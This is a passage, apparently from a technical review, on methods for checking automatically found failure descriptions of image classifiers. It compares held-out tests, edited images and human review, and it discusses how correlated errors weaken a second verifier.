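| Held-out tests | Patterns that appeared by chance | A verifier that misreads new images in the same way |
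| Edited images | Features that go with errors but do not cause them | Extra changes that nobody notices |
| Human review | Nonsense and obvious misreadings | Plausible but false descriptions, and failures absent from the images |

The value of a second verifier depends on how independent it is. If each model misreads a share $e$ of the images, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both misread is

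$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e).$$

If two models each have an error rate $e$ of 10%, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is 1% if their mistakes are independent and 5.5% if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. Replacing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 may therefore help less than expected, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder. VisDiff's evaluation was even less independent, since GPT-4 wrote most of the test, proposed the answers and graded them.

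Comparing the output of several captioning models can show which keywords depend on the captioner. The main keywords in Bias-to-Text recurred across captioners, but many others did not. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the captioners were trained on similar data. The comparison also would not have revealed the viewpoint in the reed example if none of the captioners mentioned it.

The evidence for held-out tests is better, especially when people check the images. Gao and colleagues tested the Domino descriptions that made sense on new photographs, and the classifier failed on only 7% to 9% of them. Even for a clear description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", the failure rate was just 10%. The researchers call these rates close to the baseline. They are close to the 11.5% error rate on ImageNet, which uses a looser definition of failure, but they are several times the 1.3%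 rate for ordinary photographs, so the descriptions had some value, though they were weak.

Edited images test a suspected cause of failure most directly, but an auditing model that checks the edits may miss an unwanted change, such as an extra person. Even the best model in *VDiff-Bench* got about a fifth of the questions on added or removed objects wrong. Images generated from scratch have further problems. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* compared a classifier's accuracy on generated and real images of the same groups and found correlations of only 0.53 to 0.59 across three datasets. The generator, now several years old, drew one bird with lobster claws for a head and drew the place in Moscow for "red square".

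Human review would have removed the mammoths and the fences. Lee and colleagues cite the mammoth as a reason to have people write the descriptions in Clarify, but Clarify still uses CLIP to match images to those descriptions. People also need time to spot small details, and they can be wrong about what a group of errors has in common, as students were about half the time in a study by Johnson and colleagues. The best-supported approach is to have a person check which new images fit the description, then count how often the audited model fails on those images. Gao and colleagues did this with 50 images per description, which is practical for a short list of descriptions but not for the thousands that some tools produce.
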